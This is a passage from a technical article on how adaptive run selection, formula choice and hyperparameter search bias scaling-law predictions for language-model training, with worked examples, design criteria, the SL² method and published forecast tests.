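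The guarantee requires wider intervals as the ladder grows, and the multiplier reaches 4.28 for ten runs. If the lab could only have chosen from a short list of designs, it can divide the 5% among them instead. The multiplier is then 2.24 for two possible designs and 2.81 for ten, regardless of the number of runs. The same approach works when the lab keeps only the run with the lowest loss at each size. If it keeps the best of 16 runs at $x = 0$ and the best of 4 at $x = 1$, it has chosen one of 64 possible ladders, and the multiplier is 3.36, assuming the runs at each size differ only by seed.

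Both versions of the wider interval need a known $\sigma$, a correct formula and noise that is independent between runs. Under the placement rule, the ordinary interval already covers about 95%, so the extra width only protects against rules the lab didn't follow. The wider interval is more useful when a lab made many small decisions that nobody wrote down.

### Simulating the lab's own rule

When a ladder is short and the rule for choosing its runs is known, the most practical correction is to simulate the whole study. Weng and Coad mention a method of this kind, the bootstrap, as an alternative to their formula and note that it usually takes more computation. The extra computation hardly matters when each simulated study only requires fitting a curve to a few points.

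The simulation is the one described earlier for estimating a ladder's bias, but it uses the law fitted to the real runs as the assumed truth and takes the noise level from repeated seeds. The lab first writes down its rule for choosing runs, including what it would have done after other results. It then simulates about 10,000 ladders under that rule, refits the law to each, and subtracts the average prediction error from its real prediction.

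Suppose the first two log losses are 1.100 and 0.981. The early slope is $-0.119$, steeper than $-0.115$, so the lab jumps to $x = 4$ and observes 0.640. The fitted slope is $-0.1147$ and the predicted log loss at $x = 8$ is 0.1806. In ladders simulated from this line, with $\sigma = 0.005$, the predictions are 0.0039 too high on average. Subtracting this bias gives a corrected prediction of 0.1767.

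The lab can also average over only the simulated ladders that jumped, as the real one did. Their predictions are 0.0021 too low on average, so this correction raises the prediction to 0.1827. The two corrections go in opposite directions because the first estimates the marginal bias, over all simulated ladders, and the second estimates the conditional bias, over those that jumped. The conditional bias is the relevant one for interpreting this ladder.

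In the placement example, the marginal correction reduces the bias from $0.78\sigma$ to $0.05\sigma$. A little bias remains because the simulation uses the fitted slope instead of the true one. The root-mean-square error barely changes, from $3.86\sigma$ to $3.82\sigma$, because nearly all of that error is scatter. Conditional correction can make individual predictions worse. Among ladders that took the short step, it reduces the average error from $1.97\sigma$ to $0.24\sigma$ but raises the root-mean-square error from $4.98\sigma$ to $5.23\sigma$.

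Correction helps far more when the bias is large compared with the scatter. For the ladder that kept the best of 16, 4 and 1 runs, simulation gives a bias of $5.25\sigma$, and subtracting it reduces the root-mean-square error from $6.7\sigma$ to $4.2\sigma$. This assumes that the competing runs differed only by seed. If some settings really were better, the lab would subtract too much.

The lab can also use the simulation to compute an interval, by dividing each simulated error by that ladder's ordinary standard error and taking the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. For the placement rule with its threshold at the true slope, the interval runs from 2.04 standard errors below the uncorrected prediction to 1.87 above it, a small shift from 1.96 on both sides.

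The corrected estimates and intervals depend on the lab remembering its rule correctly. The next table shows the average results when the lab followed the placement rule but simulates something else. The true slope is $-0.115$ and $\sigma = 0.005$.

| Rule in the simulation: jump to $x = 4$ if | Average amount subtracted | Remaining bias |
|---|---|---|
| The early slope is steeper than $-0.115$ (the actual rule) | $0.73\sigma$ | $+0.05\sigma$ |
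| The early slope is steeper than $-0.100$ | $0.12\sigma$ | $+0.66\sigma$ |
| The two log losses are lower than expected on average | $-0.36\sigma$ | $+1.14\sigma$ |
| The early slope is flatter than $-0.115$ | $-0.73\sigma$ | $+1.51\sigma$ |

A small mistake about the threshold makes the correction almost useless. The mistake in the third row is more worrying because it is so easy to make. Months later, a lab may remember only that it scaled up faster because the early results looked good. If it takes "good" to mean low losses when the decision was based on the slope, the correction has the wrong sign and makes the bias worse. A lab that isn't sure which rule it used should simulate each one it finds plausible. If the resulting corrections differ in sign, it is better to report the uncorrected prediction along with the range of possible corrections.

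The simulation also assumes the fitted formula is correct, so it can't detect an error in the formula. For the earlier law with a floor at 1.7, a lab that simulated from its fitted straight line would estimate a bias of less than $1\sigma$, but the actual error for the ladder at 0, 1 and 2 was $79\sigma$.

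## Planning the next runs

A lab that hasn't trained its ladder yet can prevent many of these errors, which is easier than correcting them afterwards. It could rule out feedback by choosing every run in advance, but then it couldn't act on anything it learns from the early runs. How much it would lose depends mainly on the formula it is fitting.

### Precision against bias

The mean squared error of an estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias. In the running example, a third run planned in advance gives the slope a variance of $\sigma^2/S$, which is $0.50\sigma^2$ at $x = 2$ and $0.115\sigma^2$ at $x = 4$. The rule that jumps to $x = 4$ after a steep early slope uses each size half the time. Squared errors don't depend on the sign of the early noise, so the rule's mean squared error is the average of these two variances, $0.31\sigma^2$. The bias of $0.11\sigma$ contributes $0.012\sigma^2$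 of this, or about 4%.

The table adds two designs for comparison. Its figures are calculated from the example's assumptions, not taken from a published study. Compute is in multiples of the smallest run.

| Third run | Mean squared error of slope | Bias at $x = 8$ | Root-mean-square error at $x = 8$ | Average compute of ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always at 2 | $0.50\sigma^2$ | 0 | $5.0\sigma$ | 111 |
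| Always at 4 | $0.115\sigma^2$ | 0 | $2.2\sigma$ | 10,011 |
| At 4 after a steep early slope, otherwise at 2 | $0.31\sigma^2$ | $+0.78\sigma$ | $3.9\sigma$ | 5,061 |
| At 4 or 2, by coin toss | $0.31\sigma^2$ | 0 | $3.9\sigma$ | 5,061 |
| Always at 3.7 | $0.14\sigma^2$ | 0 | $2.4\sigma$ | 5,023 |

The adaptive rule reduces the mean squared error by 38% compared with always taking the short step, so its small bias can be worth accepting. The improvement comes from the larger runs rather than the feedback, since choosing the step by coin toss gives the same precision without the bias. Planning the run at $x = 3.7$ in advance does better than both for the same average compute.

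When the fit is a straight line and results are equally noisy at every size, the precision of the fit depends only on the run sizes, so the lab can work out the best set of sizes before training anything. Early results can still help with other decisions, such as whether to cancel an expensive run when the recipe looks hopeless.

Formulas with curvature are different, because the best place for a run depends on the unknown coefficients. Suppose the law is $L = 1.7 + 10^{-\gamma x}$ and the lab knows everything except $\gamma$. A small change in $\gamma$ changes the loss in proportion to $x\,10^{-\gamma x}$, which is largest at

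$$x = \frac{1}{\gamma \ln 10}.$$

This is $x = 2.9$ if $\gamma = 0.15$ and $x = 1.4$ if $\gamma = 0.30$. A lab that expects $\gamma = 0.15$ when the true value is 0.30 would put its runs at $x = 2.9$. Each run would need 28 times as much compute as one at $x = 1.4$, and the estimate of $\gamma$ would still have 85% higher variance. A few small runs could reveal the mistake, so in this case the benefit of using earlier results to choose later runs can far outweigh the bias it introduces.

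### Criteria for a good design

Statisticians have several standard criteria for choosing observations. D-optimality maximises the determinant of $X'X$, which makes the joint confidence region for all the coefficients as small as possible. A-optimality minimises the sum of the coefficients' variances. V-optimality minimises the average variance of the predictions over a chosen region, so it comes closest to what a lab wants from a ladder.

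With runs at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ already done, a third run at $x = 4$ is better than one at $x = 2$ by all three criteria. The determinant is 26 instead of 6, for example, and the variance of the prediction at $x = 8$ is $5.0\sigma^2$ instead of $24.8\sigma^2$. None of the criteria accounts for the larger run needing 100 times as much compute.

For a nonlinear formula, $X$ contains the formula's derivatives at the current parameter estimates. The criteria then depend on earlier losses, so a poor first fit can lead to a poor choice of the next run.

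### How SL² chooses runs

*Spend Less, Fit Better* (Sijie Li et al., 2026) proposes a method called SL² ("Scaling Laws, Spend Less") that deals with both problems. A different group wrote the *(Mis)Fitting* survey. The lab supplies a formula, a pool of candidate runs with their costs, a total budget, and a target region of large configurations whose losses it wants to predict.

A nonlinear formula can fit a handful of small runs almost equally well with very different coefficients. SL² therefore refits the formula from 64 starting points and groups the solutions by their predictions in the target region. Two solutions with different coefficients but nearly the same predictions belong to one group, which the paper calls a basin. The best-fitting solution in each basin becomes the centre of a normal distribution, giving the approximate posterior

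$$p(\theta \mid \text{data}) \approx \sum_k w_k\,\mathcal N(\theta_k, \Sigma_k).$$

The weights $w_k$ are larger for basins that fit the existing runs better, and $\Sigma_k$ describes the uncertainty around each centre. The average variance of the predictions in the target region then has two parts:

$$V_{\text{intra}} = \frac1m\sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{tr}(J_k\Sigma_k J_k'), \qquad V_{\text{inter}} = \frac1m\sum_k w_k\,\lVert \hat f_k - \bar f\rVert^2 .$$

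Here $m$ is the number of target configurations, $\hat f_k$ contains basin $k$'s predictions for them, $J_k$ contains the derivatives of those predictions with respect to the coefficients, and $\bar f$ is the weighted average of $\hat f_k$ over the basins. $V_{\text{intra}}$ is the uncertainty within each basin, and $V_{\text{inter}}$ is the disagreement between basins.

The two parts can differ greatly in size. For the earlier ladder whose true law had a floor, weighting the straight-line fit and the fit with a floor equally gives an uncertainty of 0.015 within the fits and a disagreement of 0.081 between them. A run that distinguishes the two fits is therefore much more valuable than one that makes either fit more precise. SL² would detect such a disagreement only if both fits used the same formula, because it never compares formulas.

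The score of a candidate run $x$ is the expected reduction in both parts, divided by a power of the run's cost:

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{\Delta V_{\text{intra}}(x) + \Delta V_{\text{inter}}(x)}{c(x)^{\alpha}}, \qquad \alpha = 0.4 .$$

With $p$ coefficients in the formula, the whole procedure is:

1. Train the $2.5p$ cheapest candidates.
2. Refit the formula and update the basins.
3. Score every remaining candidate, averaging over the losses it might plausibly have.
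4. Train the affordable candidate with the highest score and add its loss to the data.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

In the running example, the prediction at $x = 8$ has a variance of $113\sigma^2$ after two runs. A third run at $x = 2$, 3 or 4 would reduce it by $88\sigma^2$, $103\sigma^2$ or $108\sigma^2$. Dividing these reductions by $c^{0.4}$ gives scores of $14.0\sigma^2$, $6.5\sigma^2$ and $2.7\sigma^2$, so the method would choose $x = 2$. With $\alpha = 0$ it would ignore $c$ and choose $x = 4$.

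None of these numbers depends on the measured losses. For a straight line, SL² would choose the same runs whatever the early results were, so it would cause no placement bias. Early results affect its choices only when the formula is nonlinear, which is also when using them can help.

### What the benchmark measures

Li and colleagues tested the method on 65 scaling laws in eight tasks, including vocabulary size, data mixtures, mixture-of-experts models, repeated data, and the choice of learning rate and batch size. Each task has a pool of existing runs and a set of held-out runs that used more compute. A run's recorded loss becomes available only when a method selects that run. Li and colleagues used the same fitting procedure for all methods and repeated each method ten times.

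The next table shows the paper's $R^2$ on the held-out runs, averaged over the eight tasks. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 is no better than always predicting the average held-out loss, and a negative value is worse than that. For six tasks, the budgets are 1%, 5% and 10% of the compute needed to train the whole pool. For the other two, whose runs vary less in compute, the budgets are 20%, 35% and 50%.

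| How the next run is chosen | Low budget | Middle budget | High budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | $-0.46$ | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| The cheapest remaining run | $-0.51$ | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| At random, with cheap runs more likely | $-0.32$ | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| D-optimality, adjusted for cost | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| V-optimality, adjusted for cost | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| SL² | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.79 |

A fit to every run in the pool averages 0.71. SL² does far better than choosing runs at random or by price, but only slightly better than V-optimality, which uses a single best fit instead of several basins. Most of the benefit seems to come from aiming at the target region. Removing one part of the score at a time supports this, since removing the uncertainty within basins usually hurt results more than removing the disagreement between them.

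The averages also hide failures. On the learning-rate and batch-size task, whose formulas have about 20 coefficients on average, SL² scored $-0.66$ at the low budget and only 0.22 at the high one. In the paper's opening example, which comes from this task, the method finds a good learning rate and batch size within 1% of the budget, so finding good settings is evidently easier than predicting losses accurately. For mixture-of-experts models at the middle budget, SL² scored 0.65, while choosing the runs that needed the least compute scored 0.74. On a task about parallel computation, every method scored $-1$ at the low budget, where the initial batch of low-compute runs alone would have exceeded the budget.

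The choice of formulas makes the benchmark somewhat easier than real planning. For six of the tasks, Li and colleagues took the ten formulas with the highest $R^2$ on a public leaderboard, and left out one task because its formulas fitted badly even with all the data. A lab has to pick its formula without a leaderboard for its own target. Li and colleagues acknowledge that SL² may be unreliable when the formula is badly wrong, particularly if the loss changes abruptly beyond the range of the small runs.

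At the high budget, SL² matched or beat the fit to all the data on every task. Li and colleagues attribute this to misspecification, because when the formula is only approximate, runs far from the target can make the fit less accurate near it. They also tested a fit to only the half of the pool that used more compute. It averaged 0.61, so SL²'s selection did more than drop low-compute runs.

The comparison is relevant to bias because a fit to every run in the pool involves no selection among them. If choosing later runs from earlier results had badly distorted SL²'s predictions, SL² should have done worse than the full fit. On these data, any such harm was smaller than the benefit of better-placed runs.

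However, the benchmark can't measure the bias. Each candidate has one recorded loss, so repeating a method ten times varies the fitting but reuses the same noise from the training runs. $R^2$ uses squared errors, so it can't show whether predictions tend to be too high or too low. The paper doesn't report average signed errors. It also doesn't report how often intervals based on its posterior contain the held-out losses, and a Bayesian posterior alone doesn't guarantee that coverage.

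Running the simulation described earlier with SL² as the rule for choosing runs would test this without any new training. On the learning-rate task, one of the slowest in the benchmark, each decision takes about 1.3 seconds, so a thousand simulated studies with 40 decisions each would take about 14 hours on the same hardware.

### Decisions to make before the first run

SL² only selects the next run. To limit the other errors, a lab also needs rules for the formula, exclusions, repeats and final test.

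Before training anything, the lab should write down the formula, the rule for leaving out runs, and the target, including the recipe and the test data. This prevents it from choosing whichever formula gives the most welcome prediction, or from dropping a run because it misses the trend. The drawback is that the lab may commit to a poor formula. It can limit this risk by naming two formulas, one with a floor and one without, and reporting both predictions. The lab can still adopt a third formula after seeing the data, but that formula will need a new test.

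The lab should then choose runs in a few batches instead of one at a time. Suppose it has eight runs left to place. If it chooses between two sizes each time, it could end up with any of 256 ladders. If it instead chooses twice between two ready-made batches of four, only four ladders are possible. When the 5% error is divided among the possible ladders, this change narrows the guaranteed interval for the prediction from 3.7 standard errors on either side to 2.5. Batches can also train in parallel, but if the first run in a batch shows that the plan was wrong, the lab has already committed to the other three.

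### A fixed grid and repeated seeds

The lab should fix a grid for some of the runs at the start and complete it regardless of the results. The grid guarantees a minimum spread of sizes, so chance in the early results can't confine all the runs to one region. It should include more than one ratio of tokens to parameters, since the effects of the two can't be separated if their ratio never changes.

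For example, a lab could always train runs at $x = 0$, 1 and 2, then add a fourth at $x = 4$ if the slope so far is steeper than expected and at $x = 3$ otherwise. If the true slope equals the expected one, the prediction at $x = 8$ from all four runs has a bias of $0.33\sigma$ and a root-mean-square error of $2.6\sigma$. A fit to the first three runs alone is unbiased, but its root-mean-square error is $5.0\sigma$.

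Comparing the two fits can reveal a wrong formula. With the assumed floor at 1.7 and a fourth run at $x = 4$, a straight line predicts a loss of 1.19 from the grid and 1.40 from all four runs, a gap of about seven standard deviations. The comparison is not a useful check for the bias, because noise alone typically makes the two predictions differ by about $4\sigma$. The grid in this example takes about 1% of the compute of the run at $x = 4$, but it would take much more if the lab wanted planned runs near the top of the ladder.

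Repeating small runs with new seeds gives an estimate of $\sigma$, which every correction and interval needs. With two seeds at each of two sizes, a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which falls to 2.3 with five seeds at each size, close to the 1.96 for a known $\sigma$. These intervals assume equal noise at all sizes. Going from one seed to five at both $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ takes 44% of the compute of one run at $x = 2$.

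Repeating the early runs barely reduces the placement bias when the threshold is at the true slope. If the lab trains two seeds at $x = 0$ and two at $x = 1$, uses their average slope to choose the last run, and fits all the runs, the bias at the target is $0.77\sigma$, compared with $0.78\sigma$ without repeats. The early slope is less noisy, but the early runs also have more weight in the fit, and the two effects nearly cancel. If the threshold is $2\sigma$ away, repeats reduce the bias from $0.29\sigma$ to $0.10\sigma$ because fewer decisions then depend on noise.

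The lab can use the same five runs in two ways, the second of which is the data splitting described earlier:

| Use of the repeated runs | Bias at $x = 8$ | Root-mean-square error at $x = 8$ |
|---|---|---|
| All four early runs guide the choice and enter the fit | $+0.77\sigma$ | $3.4\sigma$ |
| One pair guides the choice, the other pair enters the fit | 0 | $3.9\sigma$ |

For a single prediction, using all the data is better. A lab that plans to average the results of many ladders should keep the pairs separate, because averaging wouldn't remove the bias.

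### Runs held back for testing

At least one large run should play no part in choosing the other runs, choosing the formula or fitting it. Holding back a run can reveal large errors from any source, including a wrong formula, but it doesn't prevent them.

A law's fit to the existing runs is a poor guide to how well it will predict larger ones. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a law to models of 14 and 30 million parameters and used it to predict models of 60 to 600 million. The typical error in log loss was 0.048 on the runs used for fitting and 0.079 on the larger models. The paper concludes that the law transfers cleanly across scales, but a lab that judged the law by the first number would have underestimated its error on the larger models by about 40%. The larger runs also repeated their data up to 64 times, which made them a demanding test of data repetition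 as well as size.

For a planned ladder at $x = 0$, 1 and 2, a new run at $x = 4$ would reveal the missing floor, as in the earlier example. But the error in the straight line's prediction for that run has a standard deviation of $2.4\sigma$, including the run's own noise, so the test would miss a bias of $1\sigma$ or less. A run that matches the prediction is therefore only weak evidence that feedback from early results hasn't biased the fit.

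The held-out run at $x = 4$ takes 90 times as much compute as the other three together, so leaving it out of the fit permanently would be wasteful. Including it reduces the standard deviation of the prediction at $x = 8$ from $5.0\sigma$ to $2.2\sigma$. A reasonable compromise is to record the prediction, train the run, publish the comparison and then refit with all four runs. The lab should commit to refitting whatever the outcome, because refitting only after a bad test would be another decision based on noise. After the refit, there is no held-out run to test the new fit until the target run.

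### A log of reasons

For every run, the lab should record which results it had seen, what alternatives it considered, why it chose this run, and what it would have done after a different result. This takes a few minutes per run and prevents the lab from later simulating the wrong selection rule. An entry like "scaled up because results looked good" is too vague, because "good" could mean a steep slope or low losses.

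The Marin project, which trains language models in the open, comes close to keeping such a log. Its *Selected Experiment Reports* links experiments to a public discussion, a record of the training runs and a short conclusion. To reconstruct a decision rule, one would also need to know what the team would have chosen after other results. The team could easily write this down at the time, but it is almost impossible to recover afterwards.

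The log should include changes made during a run. Marin's retrospective on its 32-billion-parameter model describes a policy of making "evidence-driven changes mid-flight", and the team had to resolve unstable loss between about 70,000 and 80,000 steps. Such changes can be good engineering, but they mean the run no longer has the same recipe as the smaller runs.

### Predictions published in advance

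The last step is to publish the prediction before the target run begins. This prevents the lab from adjusting the formula to fit a known answer or leaving a failed prediction unreported. The announcement should state the predicted loss and its interval, the model and data, the test set, and what counts as a completed run. The drawbacks are mostly commercial, because the announcement reveals the lab's plans and may embarrass it publicly. A lab that wants secrecy can publish a cryptographic hash of the prediction and reveal the text after the run. Outsiders can then check that the text hasn't changed, and they will notice if the lab never reveals it.

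One of the clearest examples is Delphi, a set of 88 models that Marin published in 2026. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes 81 of them as what looks like a planned sweep over seven compute budgets, from about $3 \times 10^{18}$ to $3.6 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, with seven larger runs held out. Marin's documentation for one of the models, *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, reports that a preregistered forecast came within 0.2% of the largest run's final loss. That run had 25 billion parameters, 600 billion training tokens and a budget of $10^{23}$ FLOP, about 300 times the largest budget in the fit. The team used the smaller models to choose the sizes of the larger ones, but this could not bias the fit because the larger models weren't in it.

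An error of 0.2% is about as large as the seed noise measured in small models, so no method could reliably do much better. The other six held-out runs suggest that luck helped. *Meta Models* (2026) reports an average error of 0.0182 in loss for the team's forecasts of all seven runs. If both figures refer to the same loss, and it lies between 2 and 3, the forecast for the largest run was off by at most 0.006 and the other six were off by about 0.02 on average. This is still a good result, but 0.2% probably understates the method's typical error.

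The choice of fitting method mattered much more than that. A plain Chinchilla formula fitted to the same 81 runs mispredicted the losses of the seven larger runs by 0.149 on average, about eight times the error of Marin's forecasts. *Meta Models* also tested a pretrained model for tabular data, which predicted the gap between each run's loss and the Chinchilla formula. Its average error was 0.0093, though its error on the largest run was 0.032. This test was retrospective, because the results of the seven runs were already known. As more researchers try methods on the same seven runs, some will do well by chance, and the runs will become less useful as a test.

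Marin made another forecast for a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active for each token, also with a training budget of $10^{23}$ FLOP. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives a predicted loss of 2.252, and the summary published with the post reports that the actual loss was lower. A lower loss is good for the model, but it is still an error in the scaling law's prediction, and a forecaster could ensure that result by predicting a high enough loss.

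*Predict before you train* (2026), a particle physics paper, tested its law in the same order, although it published the predictions and results together. It fitted the law to 136 combinations of compute budget and model size, using at most $3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP per run, and then trained five larger models. The predictions missed by 0.26% on average and 0.66% at most. For each combination, the fit used the lowest loss from several learning rates and seeds, so some of those losses were probably low by luck. The small errors suggest that this luck had little effect on the predictions, or that it partly cancelled another error.

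All these forecasts turned out reasonably well, but we can't infer a success rate from them. Labs have less reason to publicize failed forecasts, and there is no complete record of predictions to compare with the outcomes.

Even a published prediction can influence the run it describes. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for more research on how models change during training, notes that labs use predicted losses to spot problems early in a run. If a lab intervenes only when the loss is worse than predicted, it corrects for bad luck but not good luck, so the final loss will tend to be at or below the prediction. The lab should therefore state in the published prediction when it will intervene, and follow the same policy in the smaller runs.

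## Extrapolating to frontier compute, capabilities and risk

How much harm a biased scaling-law fit does depends on how far the lab extrapolates from the training runs, and on whether it wants to predict a loss, a test score, or the point at which a model becomes dangerous.

### How distance multiplies an error in the slope

A least-squares line passes through the average of the data, so its prediction at a target $x^*$ is $\bar y + \hat b(x^* - \bar x)$. If the straight line is correct and all runs share a recipe, the prediction misses the true log loss by

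$$\bar\varepsilon + (x^* - \bar x)(\hat b - b).$$

The average noise $\bar\varepsilon$ moves the whole line up or down. The slope error is multiplied by the number of decades between the centre of the data and the target. With runs at 0, 1 and 2 and a target at 8, the distance is seven decades, so a slope error of 0.001 per decade becomes 0.007 in log loss. If the lab fixed the sizes in advance, the variance of the prediction is

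$$\sigma^2\left[\frac1n + \frac{(x^* - \bar x)^2}{S}\right],$$

where $S$ is the spread of the sizes. A wider ladder can therefore make up for a distant target. A floor that the lab has to estimate makes matters worse, because, as *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) points out, its uncertainty is coupled to that of the slope.

The weight of each run in the prediction shows where an error does most damage. Lourie and colleagues call this weight the run's leverage. For $K$ sizes equally spaced on a log scale, they show that an error $\epsilon$ at size $j$ shifts the prediction $i$ steps beyond it by

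$$\epsilon\left[\frac1K + \frac{12\,(j - \bar j)(j + i - \bar j)}{K(K^2 - 1)}\right], \qquad \bar j = \frac{K+1}{2}.$$

With four sizes and a target one step past the largest, the weights are $-1/2$, 0, $1/2$ and 1, so an error in the second-smallest run has no effect on the prediction. In the running example, the smallest run has a large negative weight, so if its loss is too high, the prediction is too low.

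A hyperparameter search can bias the prediction in either direction. Lucky runs lower the recorded loss of small models, which raises the loss predicted for larger models, and poor tuning of the small models has the opposite effect. Small models are also harder to tune. Lourie and colleagues found that 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. At those rates, a 95% chance of finding at least one such configuration takes 37 tries for the small model and 10 for the large one.

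They also work out how to divide a tuning budget between sizes. If $h_j$ is the leverage of size $j$, $N_j$ its number of parameters and $\gamma_j$ the number of hyperparameters that effectively matter there, the best number of tries is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{|h_j|}{\gamma_j N_j}\right)^{\gamma_j/(\gamma_j+2)}.$$

The allocation usually gives many tries to the smallest models and few to the largest. Its derivation assumes that repeating a configuration gives the same loss. If loss varies with the seed, the allocation again selects the best of many runs for small models and the best of only a few for large ones, so a lab that follows it should retrain the winning configurations with fresh seeds before fitting the law.

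### The ladder's errors side by side

The next table lists the errors in the running example for $\sigma = 0.005$. The $x = 5$ column gives the errors for a target three decades closer. All the figures follow from the example's assumptions.

| Source of error | Error in log loss at $x = 8$ | Error at $x = 5$ | Error at $x = 8$ if $\sigma$ halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third run's size chosen from the early slope | $+0.004$ | $+0.002$ | $+0.002$ |
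| Best of 16, 4 and 1 runs | $+0.026$ | $+0.013$ | $+0.013$ |
| Recipe improving by 0.01 per decade, then staying fixed | $-0.06$ | $-0.03$ | $-0.06$ |
| Straight line fitted at 0, 1 and 2 when the loss has a floor | about $-0.39$ | $-0.15$ | about $-0.39$ |
| For comparison: standard deviation from noise, planned runs at 0, 1 and 2 | 0.025 | 0.014 | 0.013 |

Using the wrong formula causes an error about a hundred times as large as the one from the choice of run size, but the ranking of the errors depends on the numbers chosen for the example. The best-of-many error is proportional to the noise and exceeds the recipe error once $\sigma$ is above 0.011. That much noise would be unusual for a loss but not for a benchmark score. The recipe error is six times the gain per decade, so it would be smaller than the best-of-many error if that gain were below about 0.004. The error from the wrong formula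 shrinks to $-0.22$ if the third run is at $x = 4$ instead of 2. It disappears on average, apart from small nonlinear effects, if the lab includes the floor in its formula.

Moving the target from $x = 8$ to $x = 5$ cuts the error from using the wrong formula by more than 60% and roughly halves the other errors. The formula error falls more because the gap between a curve and a straight line grows faster and faster with distance.

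The sign of the formula error can also vary. A straight line predicts too low a loss if the true curve flattens, but a formula with a floor can predict too high a loss. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the fitted Chinchilla formula did so at the largest size, about 1.1 billion parameters. The ranking of two designs can also depend on whether they share a floor. When Lourie and colleagues compared two placements of the normalisation layers in a transformer, one design eventually overtook the other if each had its own floor, but stayed behind if they shared one.

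For fixed run sizes, the errors in a straight-line fit add, so errors of opposite sign offset each other. A lab that both improved its recipe and searched unequally would have an average error of $-0.034$, smaller than the recipe error alone. A procedure with several large faults can therefore still produce an accurate forecast.

### Tests of extrapolated loss

The best-known test is still the one in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to models that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, then predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after its training began, without using partial results. The report says the law predicted the loss "with high accuracy" but doesn't state the size of the error. It also says the smaller models used the same methodology as GPT-4, which gives some protection against recipe changes, but it doesn't explain how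 OpenAI chose those models or whether it left any out.

*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) recovered the data points from OpenAI's published figure and found that they spanned about ten orders of magnitude of compute. If the small runs were spread evenly below the limit of one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, their centre was about seven orders of magnitude below GPT-4, the same distance as in the running example. With one run per order of magnitude, a straight-line prediction would have a standard deviation of $1.4\sigma$, compared with $5.0\sigma$ for the three-run ladder. OpenAI's extrapolation was therefore less risky than the factor of 10,000 suggests, although estimating the floor would have added uncertainty.

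In *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) describe in unusual detail how they selected their small runs. They trained 435 models, kept those with the best loss for their compute, and removed a group whose losses fell below the general trend. From the rest they chose four configurations that closely followed the trend of the whole set, which also predicted the losses of models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. They then trained these configurations on other datasets and for different durations. A law fitted to five of these runs predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model to within 0.7%, with 300 times less compute than training that model took.

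This is good evidence that the selected family of models scales smoothly. It is weaker evidence about what a lab would achieve before seeing any large model, because the researchers had already compared their configurations with models of the target sizes. They attribute the removed group's low losses to more optimisation steps and give some support for this, but they removed the group after seeing that it missed the trend.

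More recent tests differ in how much room they leave for selection. Marin's *About Delphi* reports the preregistered forecast from the planned sweep described earlier. *Skaling* (2026) fitted several formulas again to existing lower-compute runs and used them to predict 112 existing runs that used more compute. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026), a study of models that search for relevant text, trained every combination of five model sizes and seven dataset sizes, then fitted a law to 15 of the smaller combinations.

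| Test | Compute or scale of the target | Error in loss | Choice of the smaller runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | At least 10,000 times the largest fitted run | No figure given | Same methodology as GPT-4, no account of the selection |
| Gadre and colleagues | 300 times the total for the fit | 0.7% | Four configurations selected after a search over 435 models |
| Marin, Delphi | About 300 times the largest fitted run | 0.2% | Planned sweep over compute budgets |
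| *Predict before you train* | Up to 113 times the largest fitted run | 0.26% on average, 0.66% at most | Lowest loss over learning rates and seeds |
| Lourie and colleagues | About 64 times the largest fitted run | 0.0045 bits per character | Best of 826 to 934 configurations at each size |
| *Skaling* | 112 held-out runs with high compute | 0.60% on average | Cheaper runs from existing data |
| *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* | The four largest held-out combinations | 4.45% on average | Small corner of a complete grid |

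The table doesn't show whether selection improves or harms predictions. The complete grid left little room for choosing individual runs and had the largest error, but its error was also for a different kind of loss. The comparison within *Skaling* is more informative because every formula used the same runs. The Chinchilla formula's error was 3.9 times that of the best general formula, a difference of more than 1.5 percentage points due to the choice of formula alone.

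A small percentage error can also sound more impressive than it is. In *Predict before you train*, the measured loss of the five large models fell by only 3.5% while compute rose 24-fold. Someone who knew the average of the five losses and predicted it for every model would have been off by 0.94% on average. The scaling law's real forecasts were clearly better, with an average error of 0.26%, but the advantage is less than fourfold. They show no consistent bias, with signed errors of $-0.66\%$, $+0.34\%$, $+0.04\%$, $-0.02\%$ and $-0.22\%$ from the smallest model to the largest. The data were consistent with a loss floor anywhere from 0 to about 0.2. This uncertainty hardly mattered over the tested range, but it would matter much more for a target with several orders of magnitude more compute.

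Other developers and researchers report longer extrapolations with less detail. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), which describes the Ling 2.0 models, says the developer's scaling laws allow reliable extrapolation to over 100 times the compute. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (Li, 2026) introduces a formula that includes batch size, and it reports successful predictions at up to 1,000 times the compute of the fitted runs.

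### From loss to a benchmark score

A lab usually cares about what a model can do, and loss is only a means of predicting that. Scores on many tests follow an S-shaped curve: they stay low, rise quickly and then level off. A simple version is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,k(y - y_0)}},$$

where $p$ is the share of correct answers, $y$ the log loss, $y_0$ the log loss at which the score is 50%, and $k$ the steepness. Rearranging gives

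$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -k\,(y - y_0).$$

The left-hand side is the logit of the score, so an error $e$ in the log loss changes the logit by $-ke$, whatever the score.

With $k = 20$, chosen for illustration, the score rises from 10% to 90% as the loss falls by 20%, which takes about 80 times as much compute if $\gamma = 0.05$. The table shows the score a lab would predict with each of the ladder's errors, assuming the lab knows the S-shaped curve exactly.

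| Error in log loss | True score 5% | True score 50% | True score 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run size, $+0.004$ | 4.6% | 48% | 95% |
| Best of many, $+0.026$ | 3.0% | 37% | 92% |
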